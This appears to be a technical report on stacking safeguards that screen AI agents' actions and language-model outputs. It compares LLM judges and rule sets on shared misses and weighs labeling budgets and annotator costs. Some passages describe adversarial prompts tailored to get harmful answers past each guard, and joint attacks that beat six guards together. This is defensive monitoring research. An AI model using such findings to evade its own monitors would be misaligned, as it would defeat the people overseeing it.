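Yang tested five safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command. One is a set of 174 text-matching rules. The other four are general-purpose language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. All five assessed the same 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that should be blocked.

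Haiku and Opus, the two judges mentioned earlier, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. The correlation between their misses is 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and Opus both missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their misses were independent.

A safeguard could also answer "review", which passes the decision to a human. The table counts that answer as a miss. Its last three columns are calculated from Yang's miss counts.

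| Pair | Dangerous actions both missed | Expected if independent | Miss correlation | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 15 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 7 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 11 | 0.33 | 1.44 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 11 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
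| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 8 | 0.04 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 15 | −0.01 | 2.03 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 | −0.02 | 2.09 |

The median for the six judge pairs is 0.43, just under the break-even value. The pair of Opus and Sonnet is well above it. Sonnet added very little, catching only 8 of the 61 actions that Opus missed.

The pairs with GPT-5.5 have the lowest correlations among the judges, but the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with poor records, so Yang does not take this as a reason to use models from different developers. A fifth judge, from a third developer (DeepSeek), had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with the other four on the two sets of actions it assessed.

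The last column is Yang's own measure, the number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". It converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

If "review" counts as caught, Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, and 5.2% get past both. Since 0.105 raised to the power 1.32 is 0.052, the two judges are equivalent to 1.32 independent ones. Two layers score 2 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. If one layer misses more than the other, the lowest possible score is above 1, so Yang reports this minimum next to each result. Opus and Sonnet score 1.22, not far above their minimum of 1.15.

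This score also depends on the classifiers' miss rates. A correlation of 0.45 gives a score of 1.35 layers when each classifier's miss rate is 18.1%, but 1.30 when each is 10.5%. A developer comparing two safeguards against a break-even value should therefore use the correlation or the joint miss rate instead.

Comparing the study's results directly with 0.45 is uncertain for two reasons. First, Yang did not hold false-positive rates equal. Haiku and Opus wrongly flagged 18 and 16 of 379 harmless actions, more than 4% each, while the running example allows each half-budget classifier 0.5%. Judges held to 0.5% would miss more dangerous actions, and under the bell-curve model their misses would be somewhat more correlated. Second, the correlation varied with the source of the actions. With "review" counted as caught, the median correlation for judge pairs was 0.23, 0.33 and 0.53 on the test's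 three sets of actions, so a developer could find a different correlation for each kind of traffic.

### What a better second layer adds

Yang also tested whether a layer's own miss rate predicts how much it adds to a stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught none of the dangerous actions that any group of three judges had missed. On the set where the pack had most of its effect, all four judges already caught every action that the pack added. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught a few that the judges missed.

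Extra labels that fix only ordinary blind spots could have the same effect.

The low correlation between the rules and the judges supports using a different kind of safeguard, but with two limits. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions on the one set that their developers had not used to improve them. Even if its misses are independent of the other layer's, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses. On a further set of risky commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

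### How to count "review" verdicts

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other safeguards did. It looks excellent if these answers count as caught and ordinary if they count as missed. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, and counting "review" as caught favored GPT-5.5 in all five.

| Result | "Review" counts as caught | "Review" counts as missed |
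|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| Dangerous actions it catches that the other three judges all miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when it joins one other judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The right count depends on whether a human reviews those actions in time. If nobody does, each action either goes ahead or waits indefinitely, without a decision from the safeguard.

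The second row also shows how comparing a correlation with a break-even value can mislead. With "review" counted as caught, GPT-5.5 misses only eight actions and Haiku misses six of those, yet their correlation is 0.25. It is low because the two miss rates are so different, and it could not have exceeded 0.35.

### Failing on the same behavior or on the same input

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around a language model, using 100 harmful behaviors that the model should refuse to help with. They counted a safeguard as failing when the model still gave a harmful answer. Their main contribution is to separate two easily confused kinds of shared failure.

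The joint-miss formula and the break-even values derived from it require both safeguards to fail on the same input. Two safeguards can fail on the same harmful behavior without meeting that requirement. For example, an attacker might need one wording to get a request past a filter that looks for odd text and another to get it past a classifier that judges meaning. Each safeguard might have stopped the wording that got past the other.

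When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard against wording adapted to it, the 15 pairs that did not include the guard classifier had behavior-level correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations reveal little about the safeguards, because some behaviors were easier to get from the model than others. Two runs against the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62.

The researchers estimated how much of the association came from this difference in difficulty. When they adjusted for how often each behavior succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second method, which predicts the correlation that difficulty alone would produce, gave a share of 83%. On a model that refuses more readily, the first method gave only 34%. Yang's estimates for the judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty was scored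 and how "review" was counted. Difficulty clearly matters, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, but a developer cannot assume that any of these shares would hold for a new pair of classifiers.

Nearly everything that got past the guard classifier also got past the text filter, even though the guard's correlations with the other safeguards, between 0.01 and 0.11, again look like near-independence. The guard failed on about 3% of behaviors and the filter on 72%. With rates that far apart, the highest possible correlation is about 0.11, which is the value for this pair.

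For the same-input test, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave one set of 800 prompts to all seven safeguards. The correlations now ranged from 0.02 to 1.00. The perfect correlation was between two safeguards that blocked none of the prompts, so the model gave the same answers with either one in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the prompts with no safeguard, which reveals such cases. A developer comparing two classifiers can avoid the problem by recording which prompts each one flags instead of counting harmful answers.

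Behavior-level results also poorly predicted how the combined system would perform. The six safeguards other than the guard all failed on the same 47% of behaviors when tested separately, but when the researchers attacked the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded.

### Disagreement between graders and wide intervals

These correlations also depend on which answers were judged harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the grader. When they asked it to judge the same answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. A second grader agreed with it on 78% to 87% of a sample. One of the researchers labeled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with the grader on 79% of the clear ones but only 56% of those where its repeated votes were split. The main result held after substituting human labels where they existed, with the no-safeguard correlation moving only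 from 0.62 to 0.59.

The random error was larger. With 100 behaviors per run, the median 95% interval for a pair's correlation was 0.34 wide. One pair had correlations of 0.55, 0.69 and 0.35 in three runs of the same experiment, so a developer who ran it once could have gotten a result above or below 0.45.

### Correlated errors across language models

Studies of language models outside safety have more data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. Across 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 depending on the pair of models. The average was 0.33 to 0.35 on two similar datasets and 0.44 on a task of choosing the better of two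 answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average from 0.39 to 0.46.

Using different developers helped very little. Error correlations averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. These averages are close to Yang's 0.43, though Kohli counts errors of every kind, while a miss correlation counts only harmful cases that a safeguard lets pass.

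Human annotators were more independent than the models. Kohli estimated that a panel of annotators contained about twice as many effectively independent votes as the nine models, which implies a correlation below 0.2 between two annotators' errors. This favors human teams over models for producing separate labels. But the majority label was treated as the correct answer, so the estimate misses mistakes that most annotators shared, which are the kind a gap in a harm policy produces.

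When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation between models' errors dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. It would have stayed near 0.39 if human disagreement were the main source of difficulty. Models therefore share errors on items that people find clear, so a developer cannot find these errors just by looking for examples that annotators dispute.

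Some reported correlations are much higher but measure something else. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Because forecasts are numbers rather than yes-or-no verdicts, these figures are closer to the score correlation r than to the miss correlation ρ. The break-even values for r given earlier were about 0.78 for the either-flags rule and 0.87 for averaging. The forecasting models are near those limits, although comparing their correlations with 0.45 would suggest they are far beyond the limit.

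Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This figure can't be used as a miss correlation because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. For two safety classifiers, the same measure would always be 100% on harmful inputs, since a harmful input has only one wrong verdict.

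Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models that shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for those shared features. If accuracy has the same effect on safety classifiers, the correlation between two small pilot classifiers may rise once the developer buys the remaining labels and trains on them.

Several of these studies found that a majority vote does no better than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best one, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote's failure to beat the best model is therefore weak evidence against the either-flags rule, which needs only one classifier to catch a case. However, a test of law questions does not measure the false positives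 that extra classifiers add.

### Experiments that change only the data or the labelers

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, came closer to isolating the effect of the training data. They trained groups of two or three models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether they were employed or had health insurance. The models in a group either all learned from the same n people or each learned from a separate set of n people drawn from the same source.

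Models trained on shared data and models trained on separate data had nearly identical error rates, but those that shared data generally failed together on more people. This difference disappeared as the training samples grew. Popov and Littlewood's model of shared test suites predicts this pattern, because two large random samples are unlikely to leave out different kinds of cases. In some comparisons, though, separate data led to just as many joint failures or more.

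The experiment does not answer the budget question, because the models with separate data used two or three times as many examples in total. The models also had different tasks, and the experiment did not vary who produced the labels. In a related test, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing a base model did not always increase joint failures. Image classifiers trained from scratch on one dataset failed together more than classifiers adapted from a common base model.

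The more the training of two image classifiers differs, the less similar their errors tend to be. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models, mostly of similar accuracy. Models that differed only in their random starting point made the most similar errors, and models trained on different datasets made the least similar. One pair with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% reached 83.4% when combined. But the models with different datasets often had different training objectives too, and each dataset was a huge separate collection rather than half of one labeling budget. Dividing a single dataset may bring no gain. The paper cites a 2020 result by Nixon and colleagues that networks trained on subsets of a dataset were no more accurate together than one network trained on all of it.

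*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) reports a small version of the same comparison on handwritten digits. Doran and Reif split 60,000 training images in half, trained the same kind of network on each half, and added the two networks' outputs. The table gives errors on 10,000 test images for three versions of the network.

| Version | First half only | Second half only | Both halves combined | One network on all the images |
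|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 44 | 43 | 42 |
| 2 | 59 | 56 | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | 55 | 70 | 43 | 39 |

Splitting the data between two networks recovers nearly all the performance lost by halving it, but never beats one network trained on all the data. Both halves have labels from the same source, so the second network could not avoid the first one's labeling errors. Adding the two networks' outputs also avoids the stricter thresholds needed when either network alone can flag a case. Those thresholds would have made the split look worse.

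Only one of these experiments varied the labelers. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal and colleagues (2022) asked three groups of annotators, grouped by self-described identity, to label the same online comments. The groups differed significantly on comments about those identities. The researchers trained a model on each group's labels and compared the models' scores. This shows that the choice of labelers can affect the finished classifier, but it does not measure how strongly the classifiers' misses correlate. That would require an agreed answer about which comments are toxic, and the groups' disagreement may reflect different values instead of mistakes.

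### An experiment that would isolate separate labels

Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed isolate the effect of training on separate labels. Yang's judges are general-purpose models that follow a prompt and were not trained on labels for the task. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards that use quite different methods, and the only two that learned the same task from examples were trained on the same examples.

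A suitable experiment would need several labeling teams, because any one pair might be unusually alike or different. Suppose four teams apply the same harm policy without contacting each other, and each labels two random samples of 5,000 examples. All eight samples come from the same source, and no example appears in more than one. The researchers then train one classifier on each sample, using the same base model and settings.

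These 40,000 labels allow four comparisons at a budget of 10,000:

- **Two classifiers, one team.** There are four such pairs, one for each team.
- **Two classifiers, two teams.** There are 24 such pairs, although they overlap and so provide less evidence than 24 separate ones.
- **One classifier, one team.** It trains on all 10,000 of a team's labels.
- **One classifier, two teams.** It trains on 5,000 labels from each of two teams.

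A separate group would label the test cases and settle disputes, because a test set labeled by one of the four teams would hide that team's mistakes. Each pair of half-budget classifiers would use thresholds that give the pair the same total false-positive rate as the single classifiers.

The effect of separate labeling is the difference in average miss correlation between the one-team pairs and the two-team pairs. In the running example, a drop from 0.50 to 0.40 would change the decision, because the pair's miss rate would fall from 10.7% to 9.2%, compared with 10% for the single classifier. If the correlation stayed the same, a developer would have no reason to hire a second team for a second classifier. If the classifier trained on both teams' labels missed the fewest cases, the developer would do best to hire both teams but train only one classifier.

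## How annotator cost and label noise change the answer

The break-even correlation of 0.45 leaves out the cost of setting up a second labeling team and the errors that annotators on the same team share. The setup cost makes splitting the budget less attractive, while the shared errors make it more attractive.

### What a second team costs

Both plans require setting up one annotation team, so splitting adds only the cost of setting up a second, which includes recruitment, training, guidelines and quality checks. If that cost takes 20% of the budget, each classifier gets 0.4N labels instead of 0.5N, and its miss rate at the stricter threshold rises from 18.1% to 19.2%. The break-even correlation then falls from 0.45 to 0.41.

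A higher price per label has a similar effect. If the second team charges twice as much per label and the developer still splits the money evenly, the second classifier gets N/4 labels and misses 21.8%, which lowers ρ* to 0.38. The table repeats both calculations for other learning curves.

| α | ρ* with no extra cost | ρ* if setup takes 20% of the budget | ρ* if the second team charges double |
|---|---|---|---|
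| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

A negative value means that two classifiers would do worse than one even if their misses were uncorrelated. Either cost is therefore enough to rule out a second team when the curve is steep, but neither matters much when the curve is as flat as the one measured for hate speech.

ρ* also depends on the size of the budget, because setup costs don't grow in proportion to the number of labels. If a second team costs $2,000 to set up, ρ* at α = 0.3 is 0.31 on a budget of $4,000, 0.41 on $10,000 and nearly 0.45 on $100,000.

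For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers £234 to label German TikTok comments for hostility toward immigrants. They recruited eight people, kept six after a test on 50 comments, and ran a pilot on 200 more before the main round. The test and the pilot took £72 of the total, or 31%, though the researchers also used those labels to evaluate their classifiers. In an even earlier pilot, they had asked annotators one broad question, but the annotators agreed so little that the researchers had to redesign the question.

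Discarded work can cost more than training. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowd workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students, recruited more carefully, cost $68.75. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) reports keeping 70 of 300 crowd workers. A developer with a reliable first team would have to repeat this screening for the second.

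Labeling by specialists also takes time. For *MetaHarm* (2025), ten communication and digital media students labeled 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. They needed extensive training before and during the labeling, which took four months even with only one student per video.

### Current prices

Crowd platforms charge by the hour and add a fee. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends paying at least $12 an hour and lists a usual fee of 42.8% for companies, so an hour at that minimum costs a company about $17. An annotator who labels 100 examples an hour then costs about 17 cents per label. Prolific says the fee helps pay for recruiting and supporting its workers, so part of the cost of finding a second team depends on how much work the team does.

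Prices for expert annotators are harder to find. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives rough ranges of $0.01 to $0.10 per item for crowd workers and $1 to $50 for experts. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares the cost of crowd workers with that of language models. The table lists these figures with those from the other projects.

| Who labels | Task | Cost per example | Source |
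|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, mostly one label each | Hostile comments | $0.083 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Crowd workers, three labels each | Opinions in text | £0.41 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Crowd workers, writing captions and explanations | Memes | $0.55 | *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* |
| Crowd workers, after discards | Meaning of "they" | $0.93 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
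| Experts | General range | $1 to $50 | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| GPT-5.2 | Hostile comments | $0.001 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Self-hosted model | Opinions in text | at most $0.0025 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Opinions in text | $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |

The cheapest expert label costs 12 times as much as the cheapest crowd label in the table. If the second team used these experts and got half the money, it could produce only N/24 labels, and ρ* would be 0.20. Expert labels may well be more accurate and more different from the first team's, but they would have to be very different to make up for their price.

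Newer small models cost even less than GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. If the policy and example together take 1,000 tokens and the answer takes ten, labeling 10,000 examples costs about $1.

### What cheap model-made labels change

Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 per 3,800 human labels, while GPT-5.2 labeled nearly 26,000 comments for $28. The researchers trained four kinds of text classifier on each set and tested them against the majority votes of human annotators. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels did about equally well whether the labels came from humans or GPT-5.2. When trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four kinds did better than their counterparts trained on human labels, and the fourth did slightly worse.

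The case for putting all the labels into one classifier is weaker when labels are this cheap. Increasing the number of model-made labels from 3,800 to 24,774 reduced the error of the three successful classifiers so little that the implied α is between 0.03 and 0.06. At α = 0.05, ρ* is about 0.58.

A developer could also keep a human team for the first classifier and use a model to label the data for the second. At the prices Hakimi and colleagues paid, the second set would take 9% of the budget. If both classifiers were equally accurate, ρ* would again be 0.58. This comparison slightly favors the two classifiers, because a single classifier could also be trained on both sets.

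Two labeling teams that use the same model do not produce independent labels, because both training sets contain that model's mistakes. Using different models helps, but how much is uncertain. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Zephyr missed 73% of offensive content, while Mistral and Qwen labeled more than half of non-hateful tweets as hate speech. Errors like these differ enough that a second model could correct the first. But these models are weak labelers, and Kim and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they become more accurate.

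Other errors appear in every model tested. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven language models with crowd raters on news comments and found that all seven models tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word and 51% of those that used it, or a form of it, at least four times. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Hakimi and colleagues found that two versions each of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points.

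A model can agree well with human labels overall and still have such a bias. When Yue and Vance set both models to flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Gemma did. Yet Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise in deeper replies, where people write "you" more often, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling. A developer choosing a model for the second team should therefore compare error rates on different kinds of content.

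Model-made labels can also affect how a developer should combine the classifiers. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors. The share was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Confident errors make it riskier to average the two classifiers' scores.

### Random errors hurt both options

If annotators mislabel a random share η of examples, n labels are worth roughly n(1−2η)² clean ones. At η = 0.1, the 10 wrong labels in every 100 cancel 10 of the right ones, which leaves a net signal of 80. The chance variation in the sample doesn't shrink with the signal, so the classifier needs 1/0.8², or 1.56 times, as many labels to learn equally well, and each noisy label is worth 0.64 of a clean one.

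*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives a guarantee for classifiers trained on noisy labels in which the minimum number of labels grows in the same proportion. Its limit on the classifier's error is more pessimistic. With one label per example, that limit implies that each label is worth (1−2η)⁴ of a clean one, or 0.41 when η = 0.1.

In the running example, random errors at η = 0.1 raise the single classifier's miss rate from 10% to 11.4% and each half-budget classifier's from 18.1% to 20.4%. These rates rise by almost the same proportion, so ρ* only falls from 0.452 to 0.448. It falls to 0.44 if η is 0.2, or if η is 0.1 and the pessimistic factor applies. A developer can therefore ignore random errors when choosing between the plans, as long as both teams make them equally often.

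If only the second team makes labeling errors, the effect is the same as if it charged a higher price. At an error rate of η = 0.1, the developer pays 1.56 times as much for the equivalent of a clean label. By this measure, a crowd worker who charges $0.083 per label and is wrong 20% of the time is still much cheaper than an expert who charges $1 and makes no errors, because the equivalent of a clean label from the crowd worker costs $0.23.

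Experiments don't always favor the cheaper labels, however. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumes that good labels cost $1 and weak ones $0.10. Averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best with a few hundred dollars, and buying only good labels worked best with more than $1,024. If the errors were purely random, the same kind of label would be the better value at every budget. One would expect a reversal if the weak labels were wrong in consistent ways, since a classifier trained on enough of them learns the mistakes too.

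### Systematic errors favor a second team

Systematic labeling errors affect the same kind of example every time. Suppose a team labels a particular 4% of harmful cases as harmless, and its classifier learns to pass all of them. Suppose also that without these errors, one classifier would miss 10% of harmful cases, and so would the two together.

| Labeling | Calculation | System misses |
|---|---|---|
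| One team, one classifier | 4% + 96% × 10% | 13.6% |
| Two teams with different blind spots | 92% × 10% + 8% × 18.1% | 10.7% |
| Two teams with the same blind spot | 4% + 96% × 10% | 13.6% |

When the two teams' blind spots differ, the classifier trained on one team's labels misses 18.1% of the cases the other team got wrong, which is its usual miss rate. Buying more labels from the team that made the errors can't lower the miss rate on those cases to that level. Even with double the total budget, a single classifier would still miss 11.8%.

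If each team has a blind spot of this size, two classifiers break even with one stronger classifier when their miss correlation over all harmful cases is 0.54. Two classifiers with the same blind spot have exactly that correlation, while two with different blind spots have a correlation of 0.36.

A fairly small difference between two teams' blind spots can justify the cost of the second team. If setup takes 20% of the budget, two classifiers perform as well as one when each team has its own blind spot covering about 1% of harmful cases. If the second team charges double, the figure is about 1.6%.

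A cheaper way to use the second team is to have each team label half of the data and train one classifier on all of it. For cases in either team's blind spot, half of the labels are then correct and half are wrong. If the correct labels are enough to lift those cases' scores above the threshold, the classifier misses only 10%, slightly less than the pair. If not, it misses up to 17.2%, because it has both blind spots. The result depends on the threshold, so a developer would have to test it.

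### When teams wrongly flag harmless content

Because false positives add up under the either-flags rule, different systematic errors on harmless content count against a second team.

Suppose labeling errors cause each classifier to flag a particular 0.3% of harmless traffic, whatever its threshold. A single classifier can then flag only 0.7% of harmless traffic for other reasons, and it misses 12.5% of harmful cases. If two teams mislabel different content, their errors account for 0.6% of harmless traffic, which leaves each classifier 0.2% to flag for other reasons. Each then misses 27.2% of harmful cases, and ρ* drops to 0.26. If both teams mislabel the same content, their errors account for only 0.3%, and ρ* is 0.47.

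A developer who wants two classifiers should therefore look for annotation teams that overlook different harms but largely agree on what is harmless. If both models treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity, the error hurts the one-classifier and two-classifier plans alike and gives little reason to prefer either.

### Where systematic errors come from

The wording of the question can cause labeling errors that two teams share. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, it labeled 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. The share fell to 34%, within a percentage point of the human rate, when they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Two teams given the same poorly worded question could both make this error, even if one uses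 people and the other a model.

In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), practitioners who develop perception systems, such as those in cars, said that ambiguous or incomplete guidelines lead to consistent errors as well as disagreement between annotators. If each team writes its own guidelines from the harm policy, the teams' errors are more likely to differ, but the setup cost rises.

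Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label social media posts about American elections. Conservatives labeled fewer posts as speculation and more as hate speech than other workers did. Two teams recruited from the same part of the population could therefore mislabel the same posts even if they never communicate. Some of the differences between conservatives and other workers may reflect values instead of mistakes, as with the identity groups that Goyal and colleagues compared.

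There is little evidence on how large shared blind spots are. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 11.7% of them, and on 3.7% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The 3.7% figure is close to the 4% assumed above, but it represents only a few comments, includes errors in both directions, and may include mistakes by the expert.

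Changing who labels the data doesn't fix some errors. One comment in that study combined a sarcastic emoji with a remark about accepting people as they are and the word "Leitkultur", a charged term for the culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. Classifiers trained on labels from people, from GPT-5.2 and from Qwen3.5 all misclassified it, each with at least 88% confidence.

### Several labels per example

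Instead of hiring a second team, a developer could ask several members of the first team to label each example and take a majority vote. If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time at random, a vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But 12,000 labels would then cover only 4,000 examples. By the earlier formula, those 4,000 examples are worth about 3,600 clean labels, while 12,000 examples labeled once are worth about 7,700. Under this formula, single labeling is better at any error rate below 50%, provided new examples cost nothing.

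*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways to spend 12,000 labels on detecting offensive language. Averaged over three models, labeling 12,000 examples once scored 81.5, and labeling 4,000 examples three times scored 80.4. The paper also tested labeling 10,000 examples once, using a model to find the 1,000 most suspicious-looking labels, and buying two more labels for each of those examples. This scored 81.6, barely better than labeling 12,000 examples once.

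Khetan and colleagues proved that with their training method, one label per example is best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their image experiments, one label was also best at much lower accuracy. When 80% of the simulated workers were guessing, a more conventional method did better with five labels per example than with one. Repeated labels therefore make more sense for annotators of unknown quality than for those who have passed a screening test.

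If a developer wants several labels per example, it helps to stop collecting them as soon as the answer is clear. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, simulated labelers of known accuracy and collected labels for each example until they were 99% confident in the label. They needed 2.75 labels per example, while majority voting needed five to reach a similar error rate, so the same budget covered about 50% more examples. The advantage was smaller with less accurate labelers.

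Later labels for the same item also add less information. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted how one annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue, given other annotators' labels for the same line. In three datasets, the second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first did.

Repeated labeling is more useful when examples are scarce. A developer may have only a few dozen real examples of a rare harm, and once annotators have labeled them all, the developer can only spend more on labeling the same examples again. Test sets can also need many labels per example, and *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends up to 20 for one toxicity dataset.

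None of this corrects an error the whole team shares. If every member believes a certain kind of threat is harmless, they all vote for the wrong label, and the single classifier still misses 13.6%.

### Expert adjudication

A developer can also pay experts to correct the labels that are most likely to be wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) has one model label the data, then uses a model to find likely errors for people to check. When people checked only as many labels as were actually wrong, the trained classifiers were somewhat less accurate because the search had missed some errors. Increasing the human budget by 10% nearly closed the accuracy gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

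How much a classifier can save on labeling depends on the task. In *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020) combined human labels with labels from a classifier, for as little as one-sixth the cost of human labeling alone. But on their hardest dataset, people still did almost all of the labeling.

Most of these procedures select what to check based on disagreement or uncertainty, so they miss shared errors, as back-to-back testing does. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, for instance, has people check only the conversations on which three models disagree.

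*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) offers a stronger safeguard against bad labels. Experts label the cases where a model is most uncertain, the model labels the rest, and a separate random sample shows how many of the model's labels are wrong. The method guarantees, with a probability the developer chooses, that the total share of wrong labels stays below a limit. But it doesn't control where the errors fall, so with a limit of 5%, the model could mislabel every example of a rare harm without breaking the guarantee.

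An expert can find a blind spot only by reviewing a random sample of the labels the team considers settled. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 training examples are harmful, and the team has mislabeled 4% of these as harmless. About one in 26 of its "harmless" labels is then wrong, and an expert who checks 77 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1,000 of the examples are harmful, the expert must check nearly 700 for the same chance.

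At $1 per expert label, these audits cost about $77 and $700. The 10,000 crowd labels would cost about $830, so the $77 audit is cheaper than a second team whose setup takes 20% of the budget. The $700 audit is far more expensive than that setup, and a higher expert rate would widen the gap. A single error may also look random, so a developer might have to check several times as many labels to recognize a pattern.

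If the expert finds the blind spot and the team relabels the affected examples, the single classifier's miss rate returns to about 10%, compared with 10.7% for two teams with different blind spots. So when the training data is rich in harmful examples, an audit is worth trying before hiring a second team. The expert should not be the person who wrote the guidelines, because that person may have the same blind spot as the team.

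## Estimating the correlation from a limited number of labels

To count how often two classifiers miss the same harmful cases, a developer needs labels showing which cases are harmful. Those labels come out of the same budget as the training labels, and ordinary traffic contains few harmful cases. If 1% of traffic is harmful and both classifiers miss the same 7.7% of harmful inputs, annotators would have to read about 1,300 inputs that both classifiers passed to find one joint miss. Developers therefore need test sets with many suspected harmful cases.

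### How many test cases a comparison needs

At a miss correlation of 0.3, the pair in the running example misses 7.7% of harmful cases and the single classifier misses 10%. Suppose a developer tests each option on its own sample and wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Each sample then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (m₁(1−m₁) + m₂(1−m₂)) / (m₁ − m₂)²

harmful cases, where m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two options. That comes to nearly 2,500 for each option and almost 5,000 in total, or half of a 10,000-label budget even if every labeled case turned out to be harmful.

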